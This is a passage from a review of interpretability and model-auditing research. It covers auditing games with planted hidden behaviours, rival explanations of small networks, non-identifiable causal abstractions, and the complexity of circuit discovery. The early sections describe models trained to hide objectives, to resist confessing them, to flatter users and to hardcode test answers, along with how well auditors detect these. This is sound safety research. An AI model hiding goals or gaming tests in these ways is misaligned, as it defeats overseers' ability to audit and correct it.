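Developers most want to know whether a method can find something that a capable model hides. Researchers test this by training a model to have a secret and asking auditors to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to do whatever the automated graders used in training would reward. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data discovered the objective, while a fourth team that could only send the model prompts did not. Sparse autoencoders helped, but because the three successful teams had both kinds of access, the result does not show how much access to the internals contributed.

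Human auditors cannot repeat a game once they know the answer, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, in versions of the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3. They combined two methods of planting each behaviour with two of training the model not to confess it, which gave 56 models. The agent could always chat with a model and usually had one additional tool. It then made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

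With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools used another model to write many varied prompts, without access to internals, and raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Five tools that read or changed activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest of the four groups of models, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points on models with the stronger training against confession.

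Part of the problem was that the agent used evidence poorly. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the answers to the test cases into its code. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about code. An autoencoder helped more with a model that argued against laws on AI. The agent found this behavior in one of 16 runs with chat alone and eight with an autoencoder, but in 15 with the best prompting tools. The success rates therefore depend on the agent as well as the tool, and might rise with a better agent.

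*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) also reports that tools for reading internals were better than the model's plain answers but worse than the best prompting attacks. It suggests this may be because a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, and then its activations may contain no trace of the secret for even a better agent to find.

### What internal tools add to a few examples

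If the right prompt can get a model to describe the rule it follows, an auditor using a tool that inspects the model's internals may find the rule without learning anything from the tool. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a test to exclude this possibility. They trained 720 copies of the small model Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. Some copies learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation that cited other facts, and some to give no explanation.

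Zhong and colleagues prove that a tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most $\sqrt{I/2}$, where $I$ is the information about the model's decision that the tool's output adds to the examples and the model's own explanation. If the explanation reveals the whole rule, $I$ is zero and no internal tool can raise that accuracy.

In the experiment, a language model saw ten of a copy's decisions, with or without extra evidence, and predicted the others. These are the percentages it got right, with a margin of error of about two points:

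| Extra evidence | No explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The copy's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching uses gradients, which measure how much the decision would shift if an input changed slightly. It gave a modest but consistent benefit, while features and circuits gave none. In a further analysis, relevance scores distinguished the facts in the rule from the other facts fairly well, but scores from autoencoder features did no better than chance. This suggests that the lack of benefit was not just due to the predicting model using features and circuits badly. The features seemed to represent what the facts were rather than whether they affected the decision.

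### Two accounts of the same small networks

In planted tests, the researchers know what they trained the model to do but not exactly how it does it. They can study how in detail using small networks trained on a mathematical operation. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) uses networks with one hidden layer. Its main example is the group $S_5$, the 120 ways of reordering five objects. The network is given two reorderings and has to identify the single reordering that results from doing one after the other, so there are only 14,400 possible inputs.

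Their account uses representations in the mathematical sense. A representation assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each element $a$ of a group, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. An irreducible representation is one that does not split into smaller ones. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, and scores each candidate answer $c$ by

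$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big) = \mathrm{tr}\,\rho(abc^{-1}),$$

where $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$, and tr is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when $c = ab$, because $abc^{-1}$ then changes nothing.

Rotations of a triangle by 0, 120 or 240 degrees form a simpler group. The diagonal entries of the matrix for a rotation by $\theta$ sum to $2\cos\theta$. If $a$ and $b$ are both rotations by 120 degrees, the right answer, 240 degrees, scores $2\cos 0° = 2$, and both wrong answers score −1.

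The evidence for this account looked strong. The scores from two representations of $S_5$ explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's logits, and using only that part of the logits reduced its error on test inputs by 70%. Ablation results were also consistent with the account.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the setup and reached a different conclusion. In its account, a neuron might test whether two reorderings together move an object from place 5 to place 1. The first reordering moves the object to some place $j$, and the second moves whatever is in some place $k$ to place 1, so the object ends up in place 1 only if $j = k$. The second reordering adds 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the neuron's input, for $k$ from 1 to 5, and the first adds the corresponding number for $j$ with its sign reversed. If $j$ and $k$ are both 2, the sum is 2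 − 2 = 0. If $k$ is 2 and $j$ is 4, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4, and the neuron's activity rules out place 1. The neuron turns negative sums into zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect those cases.

The reorderings that pass such a test form a coset, and 25 of these tests are enough to identify any of the 120 reorderings. This method doesn't require matrix multiplication, and Stander and colleagues found signs of matrix multiplication only in the simplest representation, whose matrices are the single numbers 1 and −1. They also proved that coset tests would produce the correlations that Chughtai and colleagues had observed. When they made each neuron output the absolute value of its sum instead of discarding negative sums, the network's already tiny error fell by a factor of several million, which the matrix account does not predict.

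### Comparing the accounts by what they can prove

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a stricter way to compare explanations. If researchers really understand a network, they should be able to prove that it is accurate without running it on every input. Wu and colleagues wrote programs that did this in three steps:

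1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each input, calculate the smallest margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer.
3. Calculate the largest amount by which the real network could differ from the idealised one.

If the margin is 10 and the difference is at most 6, the real network must be right on that input, but if the difference could be 12, the explanation doesn't guarantee this.

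The coset account could not guarantee an accuracy above 0% for any of 100 networks trained on $S_5$. The matrix account could not give a useful guarantee either, because it left out how the neurons carry out the multiplication. Wu and colleagues then found structure that both earlier groups had missed. The representation's matrices shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves, and each neuron uses a pair of these vectors. Both earlier groups had correctly described single neurons, which have both properties, but not how the neurons work together. The new account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it took to check every input. It also explained that networks learn one representation of $S_5$ more often than another of the same size because the first needs at least 25 neurons and the second at least 100.

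The new account gave no guarantee for about half of the networks, many of which departed from it in ways the researchers could identify. A tight guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but the lack of one is only weak evidence against it, because the calculation may have been too cautious. Interventions can have the opposite weakness. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander's interventions on a network that could not be using the coset method as described, the results pointed in the same direction as before. Passing these interventions therefore did little to confirm the coset account, although failing them could have refuted it.

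More recent work explains part of what both groups saw. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that, for any finite group, training almost always drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation. The proof covers networks whose neurons square their summed inputs and that train on every possible input. The networks in the dispute set negative sums to zero instead, so the proof does not settle how their neurons combine. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) supports the coset idea, arguing that networks trained on clock arithmetic use approximate cosets.

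### From planted structure to learned structure

Whether a method can uncover a planted secret may depend on how researchers planted it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave models with about a billion parameters three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training procedures and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tested activation oracles, which describe activations in words, similar to those of Karvonen and colleagues.

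An investigator using the oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The rate was 10.8% when the researchers instead worked the quirk into the model's original preference training, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might really arise. It was 16.3% for models that had learned a quirk only by imitating another model's answers. Changing only the order of the training data made little difference. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training texts are stylistically unnatural and leave traces that make a quirk easier to find. The tools also worked best when they could compare the model with its earlier version, but many real models have no natural version to compare with.

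Attempts to plant a behaviour may also fail. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models based on the smaller Qwen3-14B. A model passed if it showed its stated behaviour on more than half of suitable prompts and clearly more often than the original Qwen did. Only seven passed, so when an auditor finds nothing in one of the other six, the behaviour may be weak or absent.

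These results are good reasons not to treat a method's success rate on planted secrets as an estimate of how well it would work on behaviour that arises in ordinary training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which uses a similar kind of test, says it is unclear whether a tool's benefit transfers. Testing a method on secrets planted in several different ways, as Szablewski and colleagues recommend, would at least show whether it works on only one kind.

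Zhong and colleagues argue that failures carry over better than successes, since a method that cannot find a simple rule is unlikely to find a complicated one. This is plausible but not certain, because their autoencoders came from the original Gemma and might have lacked features for a rule that the model learned later. Such autoencoders could do better on behaviour that the original model already had. The group networks avoid both problems, because nobody planted their structure and anyone can check their answers. Even for these networks, each of which has a single hidden layer, the best explanation guaranteed high accuracy for fewer than half.

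## Whether the evidence singles out one explanation

Researchers could prove different things with the rival accounts of the group networks, which gave them a reason to prefer one. But two explanations of how a network works might pass every available test and still contradict each other. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the assumptions of the analysis allow only one value for it. If you know only that two numbers add up to 10, neither number is identifiable, even if you are told the sum again.

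*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to explanations of neural networks. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of criteria. Under the paper's definition, two explanations conflict if they concern the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Descriptions at different levels of detail therefore do not count as conflicting.

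### Two ways to compute the same function

The function XOR ("exclusive or") takes two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One method is "a or b, but not both": check whether at least one input is 1, check whether both are, and answer 1 if only the first check succeeds. Another method is "a without b, or b without a". The two methods have different intermediate steps:

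| Input (a, b) | a or b | a and b | a without b | b without a | Output of both methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The methods give the same output on all four inputs, so no behavioural test can distinguish them. Researchers can distinguish them by intervening on the network if they know which neuron holds each intermediate value. Suppose they run the network on (0, 0) but copy in one intermediate value from a run on (1, 1). If the network uses the first method, copying "a or b" changes that value from 0 to 1, and the output becomes 1. If it uses the second method, both intermediate values are 0 on both inputs, so copying either one leaves the output at 0.

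### Matching an algorithm to a network

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, developed a general theory of such comparisons, which covers patching, ablation and most of the other methods described so far. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if researchers can translate the network's states into the algorithm's states so that matching interventions have matching effects. In symbols,

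$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

for every permitted intervention $i$, where $L$ is the network, $H$ is the algorithm, $\tau$ translates states and $\omega$ translates interventions.

In practice, researchers mostly use interchange interventions. They run the network on a base input $b$, patch in the activations that supposedly hold one intermediate value from a run on a source input $s$, and make the same swap in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of input pairs for which the two outputs then agree:

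$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{b}\sum_{s}\mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{algorithm}(b \leftarrow s) = \mathrm{network}(b \leftarrow s)\big],$$

where $N$ is the number of inputs. XOR has four inputs and therefore 16 pairs. If a network uses the second method and researchers mistake its "a without b" neuron for the "a or b" of the first method, the outputs agree on 10 pairs, and the IIA is 0.625. A correct match scores 1.

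Researchers don't know in advance where the intermediate values are, so they search for places where the score is high. A search over enough places may succeed for more than one algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement under interventions does not establish where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. To establish that, researchers also have to assign each variable a separate group of network variables.

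### Every explanation of a very small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, and then searched for explanations in two ways.

In one search, the researchers first ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on all the test data. They then assigned logic gates, such as "and" and "or", to each circuit's neurons in every way that fitted the activations. This produced an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

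The other search began with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could hold their intermediate values with an IIA of 1. It found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm.

Some of these explanations differ less than the totals suggest. Suppose a neuron's activation is $a + b$, which can be 0, 1 or 2. If researchers count anything above 0.5 as "yes", the neuron computes "a or b". If they put the cut-off at 1.5, it computes "a and b". The same thing happened in another XOR network for which the paper lists detailed results. In one circuit with 24 interpretations, one neuron meant "not both" in half of them and "neither" in the other half, depending on the cut-off. One could reply that the neuron counts, and that the ambiguity comes from insisting on a yes-or-no label. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four fitted this network, but all four were built from "a or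 b" and "a and b" or their negations. Each of the four also had several mappings because either of two neurons could serve as "a or b".

The median number of explanations rose steeply with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, it went from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. These medians leave out networks for which a search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The true numbers of explanations are higher, because the researchers had to skip circuits that kept 70% or more of the network's parts.

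Learning several tasks had the opposite effect. When the researchers trained networks with three-neuron layers to compute up to six logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as the number of functions rose to four, then showed no clear change. They had expected a decline because a network with more to do should have less spare capacity. A language model does far more than four tasks but is also much larger, so it is hard to tell from these results which effect would be stronger. More careful training helped little. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.

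The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Most of it was too big to search, so they searched only the last few layers, using activations produced by real images, and found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, it can be joined to each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209. This is good evidence that the problem extends beyond logic puzzles with four inputs, but much weaker evidence that it occurs in larger networks, because the part they searched was about as small as the XOR networks.

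### A proof that any algorithm can fit

These searches looked for each intermediate value in particular neurons, but many networks spread such values over many neurons. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to decide whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, report that no group of neurons held the value for whether the first pair matched, but that the researchers found it after rotating the activation space.

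An alignment map rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates so that researchers can intervene on those coordinates instead. Distributed alignment search normally uses linear maps, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require alignment maps to be linear.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test becomes empty if any reversible map is allowed. Any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, as long as the interventions use only values that arise from actual inputs. The proof makes five assumptions:

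1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts and digital images can.
2. Two different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would lead to it.
4. The network is wide and deep enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

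The second and third assumptions may fail in some networks, but they are realistic for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding.

XOR illustrates the proof. It has four inputs, (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), which we can number from 1 to 4. In a two-neuron layer where each input has its own activation, a map can rewrite the activation for input $n$ as $(n, n)$. Either coordinate alone is then enough to identify the input, and therefore the value of any intermediate step in any algorithm. The first coordinate can stand for the step under test, which leaves the second spare.

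If researchers now copy the first coordinate from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 0), they get (4, 1), which no input produces. The map can therefore translate (4, 1) back into any activation not already in use. For "a or b, but not both" to fit, with the first coordinate standing for "a or b", that activation should make the network output 1. For "a without b, or b without a" to fit, it should make the network output 0. Both algorithms can pass every test in this way. The full proof repeats the construction layer by layer. Unused activations never run out, because there are uncountably many of them and only countably many cases to cover.

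In this construction, the map carries out the algorithm, and the network contributes little more than the ability to produce each output. Geiger, Harding and Icard connect the result to an old argument in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle pointed out that if running a program only requires some mapping from physical states to the program's states, far too many things would count as running far too many programs. Many philosophers responded that the system's parts must also have the right causal relations to one another. The new proof suggests that this requirement is not enough without limits on how to pick out the parts.

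### Untrained language models that pass the test

The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained flexible, non-linear maps for Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. They used the task with Mary, John and the apple, in which the model has to name the person who receives something. The algorithm's one intermediate step was to check whether the giver was the first or second person mentioned.

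With random weights, models of every size reached an IIA at or near 100%, although they could not do the task. This result goes further than the proof, which assumes that the network can do the task. The two smallest models still failed the task after full training, and the maps aligned the algorithm with them too, though less accurately. The most flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout the largest model's training, although that model did not begin to learn the task until about 3,000 steps in. A high IIA with such a map is therefore no evidence that a model uses the algorithm.

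The type of map can also change where an algorithm seems to be. In small networks that compared pairs of objects, linear maps scored much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, but non-linear maps did not. A researcher who used only linear maps might have concluded that the network had finished using the intermediate values by the third layer.

### Allowing only linear maps

One response is to rule out flexible maps. Sutter and colleagues tested this on networks whose algorithm they knew. The task involved three pairs of objects, and the right answer was "yes" if the middle pair matched and at least one of the other pairs did too. One algorithm checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, and answers "yes" if either check succeeds. The other checks whether the middle pair matches and whether the first or last pair does, and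 answers "yes" if both checks succeed. They trained a separate network to use each algorithm, then measured how well both algorithms fitted each network.

With linear maps at the layer trained to hold the intermediate values, the true algorithm scored about 1 in both networks, while the false one scored about 0.75 in one and 0.65 in the other. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored almost perfectly in both networks. Only the linear maps clearly distinguished the two algorithms, but the test was easy for them because training had put each intermediate value in its own set of neurons.

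It is less clear that language models always store information linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no variable that a pretrained large language model has been shown to use in a non-linear form. But they mention small recurrent networks that store a sequence by encoding each symbol in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's size. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A circle counts as non-linear only under some definitions, because a linear map can find the flat plane it lies in.

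The restriction to linear maps, even if justified, does not guarantee a unique explanation. The 159 mappings that Méloux and colleagues found used the network's own neurons without rotation, which is stricter than allowing every linear map. Linear maps can therefore exclude many false algorithms and still leave several candidates. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps of limited size to compare circuits, and acknowledges that the alignment between a network and an algorithm is generally not unique.

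### Requiring explanations to work on new inputs

The map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting, since constructing it requires knowing the network's response to every input. Sutter and colleagues tried training their flexible map on sentences with one set of names and testing it on sentences with different names. The map no longer worked on the untrained 410-million-parameter model but still scored perfectly on the trained one, where a linear map also did fairly well. So its earlier success on the untrained model seems to have depended on names it had already seen.

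However, the new inputs have to differ in kind from those used to train the map. For the three-pair task, the researchers also computed the scores on inputs kept out of the map's training, but these were of the same kind as before, and the false algorithms still did almost perfectly with non-linear maps. Passing the test with new names is good evidence that the trained model distinguishes the two sentence patterns in a general way. To show that it uses one particular algorithm, researchers would also have to test the alternatives on the same inputs.

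Geiger, Harding and Icard make prediction central to their reply. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map can fit to it, because the map would in principle let an experimenter control the network through the algorithm's variables. But they deny that every such algorithm is a good explanation.

Their example is a circuit for comparing two pairs. One part records whether the first pair matches, and another computes the final answer from all four objects in a single step. No part checks the second pair separately, but its result can be deduced from the two recorded values, because the second pair matches exactly when they are equal. A map can therefore make the circuit look as if it checks each pair and then compares the results. But changing the supposed result for the second pair requires overwriting the final answer.

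The difference matters for new cases. If a child checks each pair separately and has learned the task with shapes and faces, we would expect the child to manage a pair of arrows in place of the faces, provided the child can tell up from down. We would have much less reason to expect this of a child who has only a single-step rule for shapes and faces. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on variants of a task. In one task, a model judges whether a price lies between two numbers, and a variant might give the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

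This seems the most convincing reply to the proof, because people usually want an explanation to predict what a model will do next. It also means that the evidence can always improve, since two explanations that agree on every input tried so far may differ on a new one.

### Accounting for every component

In Méloux and colleagues' search, a circuit only had to give the right answers on its own, so an explanation could ignore everything outside it. They suggest stricter criteria that would require explanations to account for all the network's states and give a causal reason for leaving any component out. If two neurons can each serve as "a or b", for example, a complete explanation would describe both, combining what had been two rival explanations.

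Such a rule would also block the proof by Sutter and colleagues in its present form, because the proof uses a spare coordinate in each layer to carry information that the algorithm's variables do not. The rule would not settle whether a neuron that counts to two means "or" or "and". It would also be very hard to satisfy for a large language model, since current methods leave much of the computation in error terms.

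Choosing the simplest explanation is easier, but Méloux and colleagues doubt it would work. They question whether one extra node is reason enough to reject a completely different explanation, and in their experiments simplicity did not single out one explanation. They are more hopeful about combining several kinds of evidence, as neuroscientists do.

### Accepting more than one explanation

On a pragmatic view, an explanation that lets people predict and control the model is good enough, even if other explanations fit the evidence equally well. Defenders of distributed alignment search made this argument in the dispute over dormant pathways. But relying on this view is risky for a safety auditor, who cares about rare situations, because two explanations that have been equally accurate so far might make different predictions in those situations. The pragmatic view therefore works best when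 researchers specify beforehand which predictions an explanation has to get right.

Pluralists hold that several explanations can be correct at once. Méloux and colleagues give the example of the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe motion in different terms but predict the same results. Explanations at different levels of detail also don't conflict. For example, the same network can be described as computing XOR, as computing XOR from "or" and "and", and as doing so with neurons that count.

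It is less obvious whether the 159 mappings conflict. Each has an IIA of 1, so all their predictions about swapping intermediate values are correct for the same network. They can all be correct because they usually involve different neurons or label the same neurons differently. They conflict only if someone claims that one of them is the whole mechanism, or if they imply different results for an intervention outside the test, such as removing several neurons at once. In the earlier XOR example, the two methods would conflict if both placed their intermediate value in the same neuron, because the output after the swap could not be both 0 and 1.

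Work on larger models this year has found both harmless and troubling cases. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour almost equally well, because a network has far more possible circuits than distinguishable effects. Twenty components, for instance, have 1,048,576 subsets. If each subset's total effect lies between 0 and 10, and we divide that range into 10,000 equal steps, each step contains more than 100 subsets on average. The differences within a step are too small to change the model's answer when it prefers that answer by a clear margin. A clear margin had the opposite effect in Yavuz's tests, where the neurons had to overturn the answer rather than preserve it.

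The proof does not show whether these circuits work in different ways. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested this in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters by changing the statistics of the inputs but not the task. The search produced circuits with different components, but they were functionally interchangeable. A researcher who compared only the components might have wrongly concluded that the model had a separate mechanism for each kind of input.

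*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices that researchers have to make when they look for and evaluate a circuit, and the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because that study varied the inputs rather than the analysis. But it is more worrying for the use discussed in *Explanation Multiplicity*, in which a company files an explanation of its model with a regulator. Two honest analysts could file explanations that differ in substance, and each could defend the choices behind them.

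## How hard explanations are to find and to state

With a large model, researchers may never get as far as choosing between rival explanations. A good explanation might exist that no feasible search would find, or every adequate explanation might be too long for a person to use. Either problem can occur without the other. For example, the combination of a safe is short, but finding it may mean trying every possibility. A table of a million random numbers is already written out, so it requires no search, but nobody can shorten it.

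### How quickly the search grows

Yavuz was able to test every subset of 12 neurons because there are only 4,096 of them. Each extra neuron doubles the number, so 40 neurons have about 1.1 trillion subsets, which would take 13 days to test at a million per second. For 100 neurons, a computer running a trillion tests per second would need about 40 billion years.

These figures only rule out trying every subset. A pack of 52 cards has more than $10^{67}$ possible orders, but a person can sort one in a few minutes without trying them all. How hard it is to find circuits depends on whether that search has a similar shortcut.

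### Circuit questions as exact problems

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, turned common questions about circuits into exact mathematical problems and classified their difficulty. They studied multi-layer perceptrons rather than whole transformers and treated each neuron as a separate part. One problem gives you a network $M$, an input $x$ and a number $u$, and asks for a circuit $C$ such that

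$$|C| \leq u \quad\text{and}\quad C(x) = M(x).$$

In other words, at most $u$ neurons have to produce the network's output on their own, with all the others removed.

Complexity theorists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, that is, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. This circuit problem is in NP, since checking a circuit only requires counting its neurons and running it. Adolfi and colleagues prove that it is also NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP.

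Such proofs turn a problem already known to be hard into a question about circuits. Adolfi and colleagues use CLIQUE, which asks, for example, whether a crowd includes $k$ people who are all friends with one another. A simplified network shows how this can work:

1. The input is 1, and the network has one neuron per person that copies it.
2. It has one neuron per friendship, which is active only if the neurons for both friends are active.
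3. The output neuron gives 1 if at least $k(k-1)/2$ friendship neurons are active, which is the number of pairs among $k$ people.

When $k = 3$ and the crowd has at least three friendships, the whole network outputs 1. A circuit of at most eight neurons with the same output has room for six besides the input and output neurons. It needs at least three friendship neurons to output 1, which leaves at most three for people. Three friendships among three people mean that all three are friends, so the circuit exists only if the crowd contains such a trio. Trios are easy to find, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds larger groups of mutual friends in every crowd. A fast way to find small circuits would provide one.

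These are some of the results:

| Problem | On known inputs | On all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit of limited size that reproduces the output | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a small set of neurons to patch that produces a target output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a small set of neurons that overlaps with every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
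| Decide whether the output survives the loss of any $k$ neurons from a chosen group | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Count the sufficient circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Find a sufficient circuit of any size and one neuron that it cannot lose | Polynomial time | Open |
| Find neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Polynomial time | Open |

NP-hard problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones. The class coNP covers questions whose "no" answers are easy to check, and #P covers counting problems. $\Sigma_2^p$ is probably harder than NP, because even checking a proposed solution can be difficult. Confirming that a circuit matches a network on every input may require considering every input, and if each input consists of 300 yes-or-no variables, there are more possible inputs than atoms in the observable universe. Adolfi and colleagues think this difficulty partly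 explains why circuits that look faithful on a dataset often fail outside it.

### Small circuits, approximations and easier questions

A problem can be hard in general but manageable when some quantity is small. Suppose a search for a circuit of $k$ neurons among $n$ took $2^k \times n$ steps. Finding 10 neurons out of a million would then take about a billion steps, which is feasible. If the search took $n^k$ steps instead, it would take $10^{60}$. Problems with algorithms of the first kind are called fixed-parameter tractable, or FPT. W[1]-hard problems are thought to have no such algorithm.

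Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a sufficient circuit is W[1]-hard even if the network's depth, number of inputs, number of outputs and largest weight are all small, and so is the circuit. The friendship network makes this plausible because it has the same few layers and a single input no matter how many people are in the crowd. Keeping models shallow would therefore not remove the difficulty.

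Checking for backups is easier if researchers choose a small group of neurons in advance. The computation required then grows exponentially only with the size of the group. A group of 12 has the same number of subsets to test in any model, although each test takes longer in a larger one.

Researchers might also settle for a circuit that is nearly as small as possible. For the problems of finding the smallest sufficient circuit, or the smallest set of neurons to ablate or patch, Adolfi and colleagues rule out five kinds of efficient approximation, given the usual assumptions. These include algorithms that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum, that can get as close as one likes in percentage terms, or that give the exact answer with high probability. Ruling out the second kind does not by itself rule out an algorithm that always finds a circuit at most twice the minimum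 size. The problems also require the circuit to reproduce the network's output, whereas researchers often accept a faithfulness score of 0.9. Adolfi and colleagues leave approximate outputs to future work.

Finding a circuit with one essential neuron is easy. If researchers removed the network's neurons one by one, in any order, the output would be right at the start and wrong by the end (assuming an empty network gives the wrong output), so at some point removing a single neuron would break it. The neurons left just before that removal form the circuit. Researchers can find such a point among a million neurons in about 20 tests by repeatedly halving the range in which the break must lie.

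The result may be a poor explanation, because nearly all the other neurons in the circuit could be superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular methods, which remove components one at a time when the effect is small, are good at solving this easier problem. That would explain why the circuits these methods find are often useful but larger than necessary. It is still an open question whether one can efficiently find a circuit with no superfluous parts, regardless of its size.

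### Why trained networks may be easier

An NP-hardness proof needs only some hard cases, which mathematicians construct for the purpose. Training may never produce anything like the friendship network, so we cannot tell from a worst-case result how long the search would take in a particular language model.

Some NP-complete problems, such as SAT, are often manageable in practice. SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true, and programs called SAT solvers do this reasonably well for many formulas of practical interest. Several of the circuit problems on known inputs are NP-complete, so researchers can efficiently translate them into SAT and try these solvers. There is probably no efficient translation into SAT for the problem of finding sufficient circuits on all inputs.

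A fast algorithm for every NP problem could find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out in the blog post *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Nobody has such an algorithm, but AI models now find important proofs anyway, including a formally checked one about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. This is a good reason not to treat NP-hardness as proof that a search will fail in practice, though it does not show that finding circuits in language models is one of the easy cases.

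Adolfi and colleagues defend studying the worst case by arguing that nobody yet knows enough about trained networks to say what would make them easier to explain. They accept that redundancy might help, but think the evidence so far is against general methods working well, since existing methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or too large, or disagree with one another. This evidence is ambiguous, because methods can also disagree when several circuits are valid, and having more valid circuits makes it easier to find one. If one in a thousand subsets of a certain size works, a researcher choosing at random will need about a thousand tries on average to find one, though finding the smallest could still be very hard.

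### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Each hardness result implies a limit on running time only under a further assumption. NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm if P ≠ NP, that is, if some problems in NP have no such algorithm. W[1]-hardness rules out an FPT algorithm if FPT ≠ W[1]. Both assumptions are widely believed but unproven.

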